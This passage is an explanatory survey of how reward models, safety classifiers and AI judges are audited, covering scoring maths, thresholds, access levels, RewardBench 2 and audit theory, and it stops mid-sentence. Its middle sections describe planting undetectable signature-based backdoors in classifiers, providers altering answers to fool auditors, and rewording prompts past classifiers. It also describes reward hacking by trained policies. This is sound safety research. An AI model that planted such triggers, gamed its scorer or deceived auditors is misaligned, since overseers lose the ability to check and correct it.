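# Auditing reward models, safety classifiers and AI judges

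## What reward models, safety classifiers and AI judges do, and what auditing them means

Reward models, safety classifiers and AI judges are machine-learning systems that read a text, or sometimes an image, and return a number, a label or a preference. Companies that build chatbots use them to train new models, to keep dangerous requests from reaching capable models, and to measure how good a model's answers are. All three can be called scorers. Auditing a scorer means looking for systematic mistakes in its output, which is tricky because the output is often a single number or word.

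### Where each kind of scorer sits

A reward model stands in for human opinion during training. Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the bridge in a small town opened, and the chatbot drafts two answers. Answer A confidently names a year, while Answer B explains that the local records disagree and gives a range. Training needs far more judgments about which answer is better than people can supply, so the developer collects a limited number of human choices, fits a reward model to them and relies on its scores from then on. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward model as a scalable proxy for human preferences. A training algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and they call the model being trained the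 policy.

A safety classifier sits between a model and its users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that detect requests for risky biological work. When one flags a request, the user still gets an answer, but from Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology than Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers on Opus 5 and its successor Opus 5.5 check every user request and everything else the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

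An AI judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade, usually for evaluation. An influential early example comes from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. The judge's prompt, which Lambert reprints in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contains a user's question and two assistants' answers, and asks for a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie.

These positions are typical but not fixed. Lambert notes that many developers began using judges instead of reward models to produce preference data. A reward model can also be useful after training. In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N answers from a chatbot and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

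### From comparisons to a score

A language model normally ends in a layer that assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. To build a reward model, engineers take a trained language model and replace this layer with a much smaller one that converts the model's final internal state into one number, the score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a range of sizes from 350 million to around 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. A reward model computes its score in a single pass through the network, with no written reasoning.

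The training data consist of prompts with two answers each, plus a record of which answer a person chose. Nobody has written down how good either answer is. A statistical rule that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 supplies the missing link. It gives each answer a hidden strength, r, and ties the strengths to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, which in practice means minimising the penalty −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the pairs. The penalty is small when the chosen answer already scores well above the rejected one and grows when the order is wrong:

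| Score of chosen answer | Score of rejected answer | Predicted chance of the human's choice | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 12 | 11 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2 | 27% | 1.31 |

If a reward model gives the confident Answer A a 2 and the cautious Answer B a 1, it predicts that a person would choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11, or −99 and −100, give the same prediction because the formula uses only the gap between them. Doubling every score would double the gap and raise the 73% to 88%. Training does not fix where zero lies, so a single score means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the zero point can shift separately for each prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer about bridges, while leaving the answers about cooking alone, would not change any predicted preference.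 A 5 for a poem and a 3 for a proof therefore do not show that the poem is better. The same textbook recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on fresh pairs, its calibration (whether the answers it favours at 73% win 73% of the time) and the downstream behaviour it leads to.

The rule is a simplification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the rule assumes, among other things, that one number captures all that matters about an answer, that preferences are never circular, and that it doesn't matter which annotator made which choice. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions. For example, if most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce the pattern. The RLHF Book's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* adds that preferences also drift during labelling and depend on how the question is framed. So when a reward model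 disagrees with a person, the model may be wrong, or the people who supplied its training data may never have agreed among themselves.

### Thresholds

A classifier needs one more ingredient than a reward model, because somebody has to turn its number into a decision. In Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, the classifier is a language model whose first output word is either "safe" or "unsafe". The system takes the raw strengths z that the network gives to the two words and computes

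p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe))

This is the sigmoid again, applied to the gap between the scores of two labels for one text. Each result can therefore be read on its own as a degree of confidence that the text is unsafe. The system flags the text if p(unsafe) reaches a threshold, which Wang and Li let the operator set anywhere between 0 and 1. It would flag a text with a probability of 0.4 at a threshold of 0.3, but not at 0.5. In an example from the documentation for OpenAI's *Moderation* service, the service scores a single frame from a war film in thirteen categories of harm. It flags the frame for violence, which scores 0.86, but not for graphic violence, which scores 0.38.

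A classifier that looks for harm makes a false positive when it flags a harmless request and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more borderline cases but also causes more false alarms. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the developer has to improve the classifier. Choosing a threshold means weighing the harm each kind of error would do. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged that one serious misuse could be catastrophic while a false alarm was only a nuisance. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules behind the classifier in more detail and retrained it. In Anthropic's own tests, this cut the number of biology-related requests that fell back to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

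### Written verdicts

An AI judge's prompt sets the criteria for its verdicts, as training data do for a reward model. The MT-Bench prompt lists criteria including helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and instructs the judge to ignore the length and order of the answers. Other prompts contain a rubric, a written list of criteria with a scheme for turning them into a grade. The judge then writes its reasons and grade as ordinary text. Since language models choose their words partly at random, the same judge can reach different verdicts on the same pair of answers. Lambert mentions a common remedy, setting the randomness to zero, which makes verdicts repeatable but not more accurate.

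Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a tradeoff between AI judges and reward models. Anyone can read and edit a judge's rubric, but developers check it against only a small set of human preferences. A reward model learns from a large number of human choices, but it also picks up whatever else those choices reflect, including annotators' habits and a preference for flattery, and nobody can read what it has learned.

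### Why small errors matter

Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a quirk, such as a stock phrase, that a reward model scores far too highly. A test on ordinary answers would hardly reveal the quirk. But a developer who draws 1,000 answers and keeps the top scorer has a 63% chance of drawing at least one that contains it, and will keep such an answer if the quirk raises the score more than any real improvement does. Training has a similar effect over many rounds. Answers with the quirk score higher, so the algorithm makes them more frequent, even if the policy contains no representation of the scorer. This is called reward hacking, which means that a policy gains score through a flaw in the scorer rather than through better answers. Sodhi and colleagues give a more ordinary example, a reward model that values a concrete, usable answer above an accurate one. It could steer a policy towards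 confidently making things up, and further training would make the fault worse. People can apply the same pressure by hand, for example by rewording a request until it gets past a classifier. A scorer's average accuracy on everyday text is therefore a poor guide to how well it will hold up when people or algorithms search for its mistakes.

### What counts as an audit

Definitions of an AI audit vary in scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers whole companies. In its definition, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific requirements.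 For a scorer, an audit is the narrower task of searching for systematic error relative to a stated purpose.

Errors are systematic when they follow a pattern. Two reward models can have the same accuracy, each picking the worse answer in 5% of pairs, and still affect training differently. Random errors add noise, much of which cancels out, while errors that always happen because the worse answer was longer give the policy a steady incentive to ramble.

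The purpose a system is judged against matters just as much. In the bridge example, a reward model that puts Answer A first is correct if it is meant to predict the choices of annotators who like confidence, but wrong if the developer wanted it to reward honesty about uncertain facts. Similarly, an auditor who counts blocked homework questions would rate Fable 5's first biology classifier very poorly, while one who checks whether anything dangerous got through would rate it much better. Neither auditor is mistaken, because they are judging it for different purposes, so a finding is hard to use if it doesn't state its purpose.

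A clean result for a scorer is also limited in scope and time. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole system by an evaluation of one component, and they want findings to expire when the conditions behind them change. OpenAI, for example, plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and tells customers that they may need to recalibrate rules built on its scores.

### Why a score is hard to audit

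An auditor learns little from each query to a reward model. The model returns only a number, whereas a chatbot may reply with several paragraphs, any of which can give the auditor a lead. The number means nothing until the auditor compares it with another score, and the comparison shows only which input scored higher and by how much. There are also far too many possible inputs to test them all. Many open reward models are built on Llama 3 models, whose vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows more than 16 billion possible two-token answers.

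An auditor cannot question a reward model, because the layer that would have produced words is gone and the model can only score the question. An auditor can learn little more by questioning a classifier with two permitted outputs. Neither takes actions that someone could observe over time, unlike an AI agent working on a long task. AI judges are a partial exception because they write reasons for their verdicts. Those reasons suggest where to look, although they may leave out what actually influenced the verdict.

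To show that a scorer made an error, an auditor needs a reference from outside the scorer, such as human labels, verified facts, a written rule or the verdict of a stronger judge. For example, someone has to check the town archive to establish whether Answer A deserved its 2, however many scores the auditor has collected. References cost money. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on cheaper auditing, starts from an observation most practitioners share, that a single audit record may require a human or otherwise expensive evaluation. References can also be wrong, and an auditor who uses a stronger judge as the reference inherits that judge's errors.

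### Levels of access

What an auditor can learn depends on the access the developer gives. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read the scores. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights, the internal activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes a text) and the gradients (how a small change in the input or the weights would change the score), and can train the system further. Casper and colleagues also describe intermediate "grey-box" levels and, separately, "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Outside-the-box access is very useful for auditing a scorer because the instructions to the annotators are often the closest thing to a statement of the scorer's purpose.

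Ordinary users have less than black-box access. When a request triggers a classifier on Opus 5.5, the user sees a notice that the conversation has moved to another model but does not see a score. An auditor who can query a complete chatbot freely may still be unable to tell which part of it produced a refusal, because black-box access does not allow anyone to study a system's input and output filters separately, as Casper and colleagues observe. They add that black-box testing is unreliable for finding rare failures and planted faults, and that a developer who knows the test questions in advance can correct the outputs on those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who has the weights can search for bad inputs far more efficiently and look for the internal cause of a bad score. Reward models with public weights were scarce for years, and Christian and colleagues give this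 as the main reason so few researchers had studied reward models.

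## What can be proved about a scorer from its scores

An auditor with black-box access gets a list of inputs and scores. Cryptographers and learning theorists have worked out how much an auditor can prove from such a list. Most of their results concern yes-or-no classifiers, so they apply directly to safety classifiers. They also apply to a reward model if the auditor only checks which of two answers it scores higher.

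### Faults that only the builder can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on past applications, but checking for a backdoor, a planted fault that shows only when the input contains a secret trigger, is much harder. The company could use a backdoor to sell applicants a tiny edit, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

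The company can build one out of digital signatures, which software makers use to show that an update comes from them. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes another. The secret key lets the signer compute a signature, which is a string of bits, for any message. Anyone can use the public key to check that a signature fits a message, but without the secret key nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many others.

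To plant the backdoor, the company adds a signature checker that runs alongside an ordinary classifier. The checker treats most of each input as a message and the few remaining bits as a possible signature. On almost every input the signature is invalid, and the system returns the ordinary classifier's verdict. When the signature is valid, the system returns whatever verdict the company wants. For a paying applicant, the company computes the valid signature and writes it into those remaining bits.

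However cleverly a black-box auditor chooses inputs, they have no realistic chance of finding even one on which the doctored classifier differs from the clean one, because that would amount to forging a signature. The proof assumes that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but most of modern cryptography depends on it. The construction works for any classifier, so the builder of a safety classifier could use it, for example by hiding the signature in the spacing of a long prompt.

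An auditor with the weights might notice the signature checker, since Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it. But they also prove that, for some training methods, a backdoor can survive white-box inspection. One of these methods, random Fourier features, uses a network with a single hidden layer, whose weights are randomly generated and stay fixed while training adjusts only the output layer. A malicious company can follow the method exactly and tamper only with the random numbers. It chooses weights that fall at regular intervals along a secret direction but look like ordinary noise to anyone who doesn't know that direction. Adding the secret direction to an input shifts every wave in the hidden layer by half a period, which flips the sign of every feature and reverses the verdict. To tell the doctored weights from honest ones, an auditor would have to solve lattice problems that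 cryptographers consider hard enough to use as the basis for quantum-resistant encryption. A similar construction for another kind of one-layer network relies on the difficulty of finding a sparse pattern in noisy data.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the white-box result to deep networks. Their backdoor lets the builder change any input considerably while barely changing the output. The honest and doctored weights follow almost the same probability distribution, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. But the construction requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers to roughly preserve distances. Scorers built on language models don't meet the first requirement, because their first layer is a trained table of token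 representations. Bogdanov and colleagues also mention a 2024 construction that covers some language models using a heavy form of program obfuscation, but they consider it far from practical. For the scorers in use today, the signature checker is probably the more realistic threat, and an auditor with the weights has at least some chance of spotting it.

Since detection may be hopeless, Goldwasser and colleagues also look at defences that don't need it. If the training method is standard, the client can supply the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the builder used them. The client can also add noise to each input and average the verdicts. This neutralises any trigger much smaller than the noise, but a builder who knows how much noise to expect can design a larger trigger. Further training is an unreliable defence too. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a builder can rewrite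 any network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent, the usual training procedure, no longer changes it.

### What a limited number of queries can settle

Even without a backdoor, an auditor can make only a limited number of queries. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a safety classifier flags harmless posts in one dialect more often than in another. The difference between the two flagging rates is called the demographic parity gap. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, note that it is straightforward to estimate by drawing random posts from each group and comparing the rates. For any type of model, estimating the gap to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² queries, so halving the error takes four times as many.

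The auditor's estimate may not hold after the audit, because many other classifiers would have given the same answers to the auditor's queries. Learning theorists call this set of classifiers the version space. A company could pass the audit, switch to another classifier in the set, and still answer every audit query as before. Yan and Zhang therefore call an audit manipulation-proof only if every classifier in the set has a gap within ε of the auditor's estimate.

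Random sampling can fail this test badly. Suppose the auditor checks a random 500 of the 1,000 posts in one dialect, and the classifier flags 100 of those 500. The auditor would estimate a flagging rate of 20%. But if the company's type of model can produce any pattern of verdicts on the other 500 posts, the rate over all 1,000 could be anything from 10% (none of the rest flagged) to 60% (all of them flagged). Yan and Zhang use a case like this to show that the gap can shift by up to 1/2 after an accurate audit.

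The auditor can do better if the company has committed to a simple type of model. A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, so each verdict restricts what the others can be. For well-behaved data, the number of well-chosen queries needed to determine the whole classifier grows only with d log(1/ε), where d is the number of features. Yan and Zhang also describe the best deterministic strategy for any finite set of models. At each step, the auditor chooses the query that minimises the number of further queries needed in the worst case, and stops when all the models still consistent with the answers have gaps within 2ε of each other. Computing these queries is intractable, so they offer a randomised approximation that needs somewhat more queries.

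*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a type of model can fit any labels, no strategy for choosing queries beats random sampling, because the verdict on one input gives no information about any other. Before the audit, the gap between the two groups could be anywhere from −1 to +1, a range of 2. The audit narrows that range only by the sum of the fractions checked in each group, so checking a tenth of both groups leaves a range of 1.8. The same limits apply to an auditor who doesn't know what type of model the company uses.

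In experiments accompanying this proof, Godinot and colleagues trained linear models, simple neural networks and two kinds of tree-based model on three small tabular datasets, using 500 settings in all, and audited 10% of each dataset. The room for manipulation grew with a model's ability to fit random labels. On the largest dataset, about incomes, the linear models left very little room, while the most flexible models came close to the maximum of 2. The effect was weaker on a dataset about reoffending. The experiments included no language models, but a scorer with billions of parameters can presumably memorise the verdicts on any audit set of practical size, which would make it among the hardest to audit. No fixed audit set can certify a bias repair, according to a related theorem relevant to training against the score.

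Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, reduce the number of queries an audit needs by reconstructing only how the model treats members of one group relative to members of another, rather than the whole model. The number of queries depends partly on how many of these comparisons a type of model can alter one at a time, which answers a question that Yan and Zhang had left open. The bounds on this number still grow with the flexibility of the model, so the method looks more promising for simple classifiers than for language models.

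### Providers who alter their answers

A provider can also cheat during the audit by recognising the auditor's queries and answering them differently. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found, so the regulators' searches made the platform look much cleaner than it was.

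Godinot and colleagues calculate how many answers a provider has to change. Let d be the true gap on the audit set, ε the permitted gap and n the number of items in the smaller group. Changing one verdict in the smaller group moves that group's rate by 1/n, and a change in the larger group moves its rate by no more than that. The provider therefore needs at least

m = (d − ε) × n

changes, rounded up. With a true gap of 0.12, a permitted gap of 0.05 and 500 items in the smaller group, that comes to 0.07 × 500 = 35. For example, if the classifier flags 110 of the 500 posts in one dialect (22%) and 10% of the posts in the other, a provider who clears 35 of the 110 brings the first rate down to 15%. The classifier now passes, and users still get the old one.

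The auditor can try to catch this with control items, which Godinot and colleagues call canaries. The auditor already knows the real verdict on these inputs, for example from querying the public service as an ordinary user. If the provider changes m of n answers, and each of the auditor's k canaries has a probability q of escaping the provider's notice, the auditor catches at least one change with probability 1 − (1 − q·m/n)^k. With 500 items in each group, 35 changes are 3.5% of the answers. If q is 0.8, an auditor with five canaries catches the provider 13% of the time.

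Godinot and colleagues propose an "oblivious" audit, in which the provider never learns which items the auditor checks. The two sides first agree on a candidate set much larger than the audit set. The provider labels all of it and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which commits the provider to those labels. The auditor then picks the audit set at random and fetches only its labels by private information retrieval. To fetch a label, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a one at that label's position and zeros everywhere else. The provider multiplies the list by the whole table of labels without decrypting it, so it doesn't learn which label the auditor wanted. Only the auditor can decrypt the result, which reveals nothing about the other labels. A query on an 8-gigabyte database took under four seconds.

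Suppose the candidate set is ten times as large as in the example, with 5,000 items per group and the same rates. Reducing the gap to exactly 0.05 now takes 350 changes, but the provider would pass only about half the time, since the gap in a random sample is as likely to land above the true value as below it. To pass reliably, the provider has to overcorrect. Godinot and colleagues give a number of changes that is guaranteed to be enough, but their formula includes a safety margin, which for 500 sampled items per group and 95% confidence is about 0.13. That is more than the whole tolerance of 0.05, so the formula cannot be applied here. A provider who removes the gap completely would still pass almost every time, at a cost of 0.12 × 5,000 = 600 changes:

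| Audit | Answers the provider gives | Changed | Share changed | Caught by 5 canaries | Caught by 50 canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider knows the audit set | 1,000 | 35 | 3.5% | 13% | 76% |
| Audit set hidden among candidates | 10,000 | 600 | 6% | 22% | 91% |

The number of changes rises seventeenfold, but the chance of detection rises much less, because it depends on the share of answers changed. Hiding the audit set helps mainly by forcing the provider to overcorrect. The experiments show the same pattern. On data about reoffending, with race as the protected attribute, the number of changes rose from 39 to 156, and the chance of detection with 50 canaries rose from 68% to 90%. Of the three datasets, the closest to a safety classifier's work was a set of social media posts labelled for hate speech. The smallest language group made up 8% of the posts and the gap was tiny, so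 the chance of detection with 50 canaries was 1.5% without the protocol and 2.8% with it.

### If nobody is cheating

The results on backdoors and altered answers assume that somebody wants to deceive the auditor. Many faults in real scorers are accidental, arising for example because annotators liked long answers or because the training data had few examples of some dialect. Theorems about planted faults give no reason to think that accidental ones are hard to find. If a provider answers honestly, a random sample is enough to measure a common bias.

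Even an audit with many queries can miss a rare fault that isn't hidden by cryptography. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how to test whether a feature affects a classifier's verdict. The simplest method is to query random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the feature changes the verdict in 1% of pairs, about 300 pairs give a 95% chance of finding an example. If it changes the verdict in one pair in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 pairs for the same chance.

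Yadav and colleagues also show how much an auditor loses by seeing only the verdict. If the provider of a linear classifier truthfully returns, with each verdict, the nearest input that would have received the opposite one, the auditor needs only one query to learn which features have nonzero weight, because those are the features that differ between the two inputs. Reward models and most safety classifiers don't return such an input.

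Some of the worry about switched models also applies to honest companies, because they retrain their classifiers too, as Anthropic did with its biology classifier. Answers collected before retraining put almost no mathematical limit on how a flexible model behaves afterwards, although a well-meant update is unlikely to be the worst possible.

Companies often buy preference data from outside, and a contributor could plant a backdoor by mislabelling examples that contain a trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor planted through labels alone cannot have the protection of a digital signature. The attack works only if a model can learn the trigger rule from labelled examples through ordinary training. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore learn the rule by running the same training.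 The argument also covers poisoned preference pairs that reach a policy through a reward model.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The defender still needs examples that contain the trigger, which empirical methods for trigger recovery aim to provide. Even so, a developer worried about bad annotators is in a better position than an outside auditor who distrusts the developer, because the developer controls the weights and the random numbers.

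### Distances between reward functions

A flagging gap measures only one property of a scorer. An auditor of a reward model would also like to know how far the whole function is from the right one, and how much damage the difference could do in training. A labelled test set cannot show this, because training shifts the policy towards answers that the test set may not contain. The auditor could instead train a policy and inspect its behaviour, but this is expensive, and a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward model.

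Theorists have therefore looked for a way to measure the distance between reward functions. In their setting, a policy takes actions that move it through a series of states. Each step earns a reward, and the goal is to maximise the total, with later rewards counting for less. Subtracting one function from another is misleading, because multiplying all rewards by ten changes the numbers a lot but leaves the best policy the same. Two functions with tiny values can also be numerically close and still rank every policy in opposite order.

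Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which ignores two kinds of harmless difference. One is multiplication by a positive number. The other, potential shaping, replaces the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ with

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any function of the state and γ, a number below 1, is the discount per step. In effect, the policy receives a bonus on entering a state and pays it back on leaving. Over a long run only a term for the starting state remains, which the policy cannot influence. For a reward model that scores complete answers, the starting state is the prompt, so this matches the free zero point for each prompt that training on comparisons leaves open.

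EPIC first removes any potential shaping from both reward functions. It then computes their correlation ρ over steps sampled from a chosen coverage distribution, and converts ρ into a distance D = √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance ranges from 0 for equivalent functions to 1 for exact opposites. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1.

The distance limits the regret, which is the amount of true reward R that a developer loses by optimising the learned function in place of the true one:

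regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true rewards, and K describes how well the sample covers what the two optimal policies do. If a fully optimised policy uses some stock phrase 1,000 times as often as the sample contains it, K is at least 1,000 and the guarantee becomes 1,000 times weaker. So the bound is weakest in the case auditors worry about most, when a policy has learned to give an unusual kind of answer that scores highly.

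Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances with stronger guarantees. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) ignores the differences that EPIC ignores, and also ignores shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leave its expected reward unchanged. Two reward functions then have distance zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. If the learned function rates policy B at least as highly as policy A, switching from A to B lowers the true reward by at most a constant times the STARC distance times the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. They show that EPIC gives neither bound when the loss is measured relative to the difference between the best and worst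 policies.

STARC is more precise than EPIC, but its distance depends on how the environment responds to actions, which EPIC leaves out. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the standard version of STARC had a correlation of 0.86 with actual regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. Estimates in larger environments can be rough. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between two equivalent reward functions was 0.90 instead of 0. Even so, ranking four functions by their estimated distance from the true reward function gave the expected order.

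An auditor's main obstacle is that both distances need a reference reward function. Human preference labels don't provide one, since they are only choices between pairs of answers. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that comparison with a true reward function is rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing reward models with each other and putting more trust in those that form a large cluster. Agreement is weak evidence, though, if the models learned from the same annotators, because they may share the same bias. Another suggestion is to build a proxy for the true function once and measure every reward model against it. If the proxy is within 0.1 of the true function, a reward model's EPIC distance from the true function is at most its distance from the proxy plus 0.1, but someone first has to show that the proxy is that close.

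### A guarantee for part of a guardrail

With access to a safety classifier's weights, one can prove something positive about only a small part of it. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) certifies the final layer. A safety classifier built on a language model first turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, the model's internal representation of the prompt. The final layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and applies the sigmoid to get the score.

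Kezins and colleagues collected the representations of 10,000 known toxic prompts and drew a box around them, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each coordinate. The lowest total anywhere in the box is

Σ min(w·l, w·u) + b

where w is the weight for that coordinate. The sigmoid never decreases, so the lowest total also gives the lowest score. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box, including infinitely many that nobody has tested. For example, take two coordinates with weights 2 and −1, limits of 1 to 3 and 0 to 4, and b = 0. The lowest total is 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2, which gives a score of 0.12. At a threshold of 0.5, the certificate fails.

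Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, and every box failed for all three, even when the researchers split the prompts into clusters and drew a smaller box around each. A box can fail because it contains empty corners that no real prompt would reach. These boxes also failed because some of the toxic prompts used to build them scored between 0.002 and 0.07, far below the thresholds, and a box that contains a missed prompt cannot pass. An ordinary labelled test would have found the same misses.

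They also tried a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. They modelled the toxic representations as a mixture of bell curves and calculated what share of the mixture lies above the threshold:

| Classifier built on | Accuracy on 200 test prompts | Box certificate | Share of modelled toxic region flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90% | failed | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 80% | failed | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.5% | failed | 80% |

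The least accurate classifier has the highest certified share. The figures are not fully comparable, because the Llama model's representations were too large for the more detailed type of curve used for the other two. A developer can also raise the share simply by lowering the threshold, and a classifier that flagged everything would have a certified share of 100%. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share from 55% to 100%, but false alarms reduced its accuracy from 90% to 70.5%.

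The certified region also covers very little of language, only toxicity as represented by one collection of prompts. Requests about weapons or self-harm get no certificate unless someone adds examples of them. The region consists of internal representations, and Kezins and colleagues cannot turn a failing point back into a readable prompt. The proof does not cover the much larger part of the network that produces these representations. If an attacker rewords a toxic request so that its representation lands outside the region, the guarantee no longer applies.

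## Checking scores against labelled examples

Most audits of scorers test them on labelled examples rather than proving them correct. The auditor collects inputs with agreed right answers, runs the scorer on them and counts how often its output matches the answer. The method works for reward models, safety classifiers and AI judges, and it costs little once the labels are paid for. But the same percentage of matches can be excellent or useless, depending on where the examples came from, who labelled them and what the scorer is for.

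### How RewardBench 2 tests reward models

A labelled test for a reward model usually consists of prompts with one better and one worse answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the task harder by supplying several wrong answers. In most of the benchmark, the reward model scores four answers to a prompt and passes if the single right one scores highest, so random scores would pass 25% of the time instead of 50%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts come from real, previously unreleased conversations with chatbots. The researchers also made sure that no prompt appeared in twenty popular tests of language models, because they wanted to find out whether the benchmark predicts results on such tests. Shared prompts would have made it look more predictive than it was.

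The six domains differ in how the researchers decided which answers were right:

| Domain | Prompts | What a right answer does | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids false claims | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a rule such as "answer without the letter u" | A program, then by hand |
| Maths | 183 | Reaches the correct result | Majority vote, then by hand |
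| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as appropriate | A rubric applied by GPT-4o, then by hand |
| Focus | 495 | Stays on the question | Wrong answers respond to an altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any of several correct answers | By hand |

The factuality labels are the most open to doubt, because they inherit any error that the two language models share. The ties domain tests how a reward model scores answers when several are correct, which ordinary accuracy leaves out. For example, a chatbot asked for a colour of the rainbow can say red or green. A good reward model scores every correct colour above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong is wider than the spread among the correct colours. Otherwise training would push the policy towards a single colour.

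Reward models scored about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on its predecessor. The best one averaged 84.1%, with 98.4% on focus but only 66.3% on precise instructions. AI judges took the same test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, averaged 79.5%. It beat all the top reward models at maths but did worse than most of them on focus.

These percentages are useful to a developer only if they predict how a reward model performs in use. Malik and colleagues first tested 113 reward models in best-of-N sampling. They used one small language model to generate 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, then graded the answer that each reward model scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87, high enough to make the benchmark a sensible way to choose a reward model for best-of-N sampling.

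The benchmark was much less informative about training. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B, with each of 17 reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. These policies roughly matched the 60.3 achieved by a simpler method that learns from preference pairs without a reward model.

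A reward model's lineage, meaning the model it was built from, mattered more than its benchmark score. Llama 3.1 Instruct and the Tulu policy descend from the same Llama base, but reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the policy, even when they had top benchmark scores. Results were also worse when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. The lineage gap remained when the researchers changed the penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point. Other benchmarks predicted training results just as poorly. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading that reward model.

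### Why the spread of scores matters

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on the distances between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers a policy gives to a prompt. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean score. Suppose a policy gives a good and a bad answer equally often. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the answers correctly, but the variance is 0.16 for the first and 0.0001 for the second.

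Razin and colleagues prove that low variance makes training slow, however accurate the reward model is. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as

variance^(−1/3)

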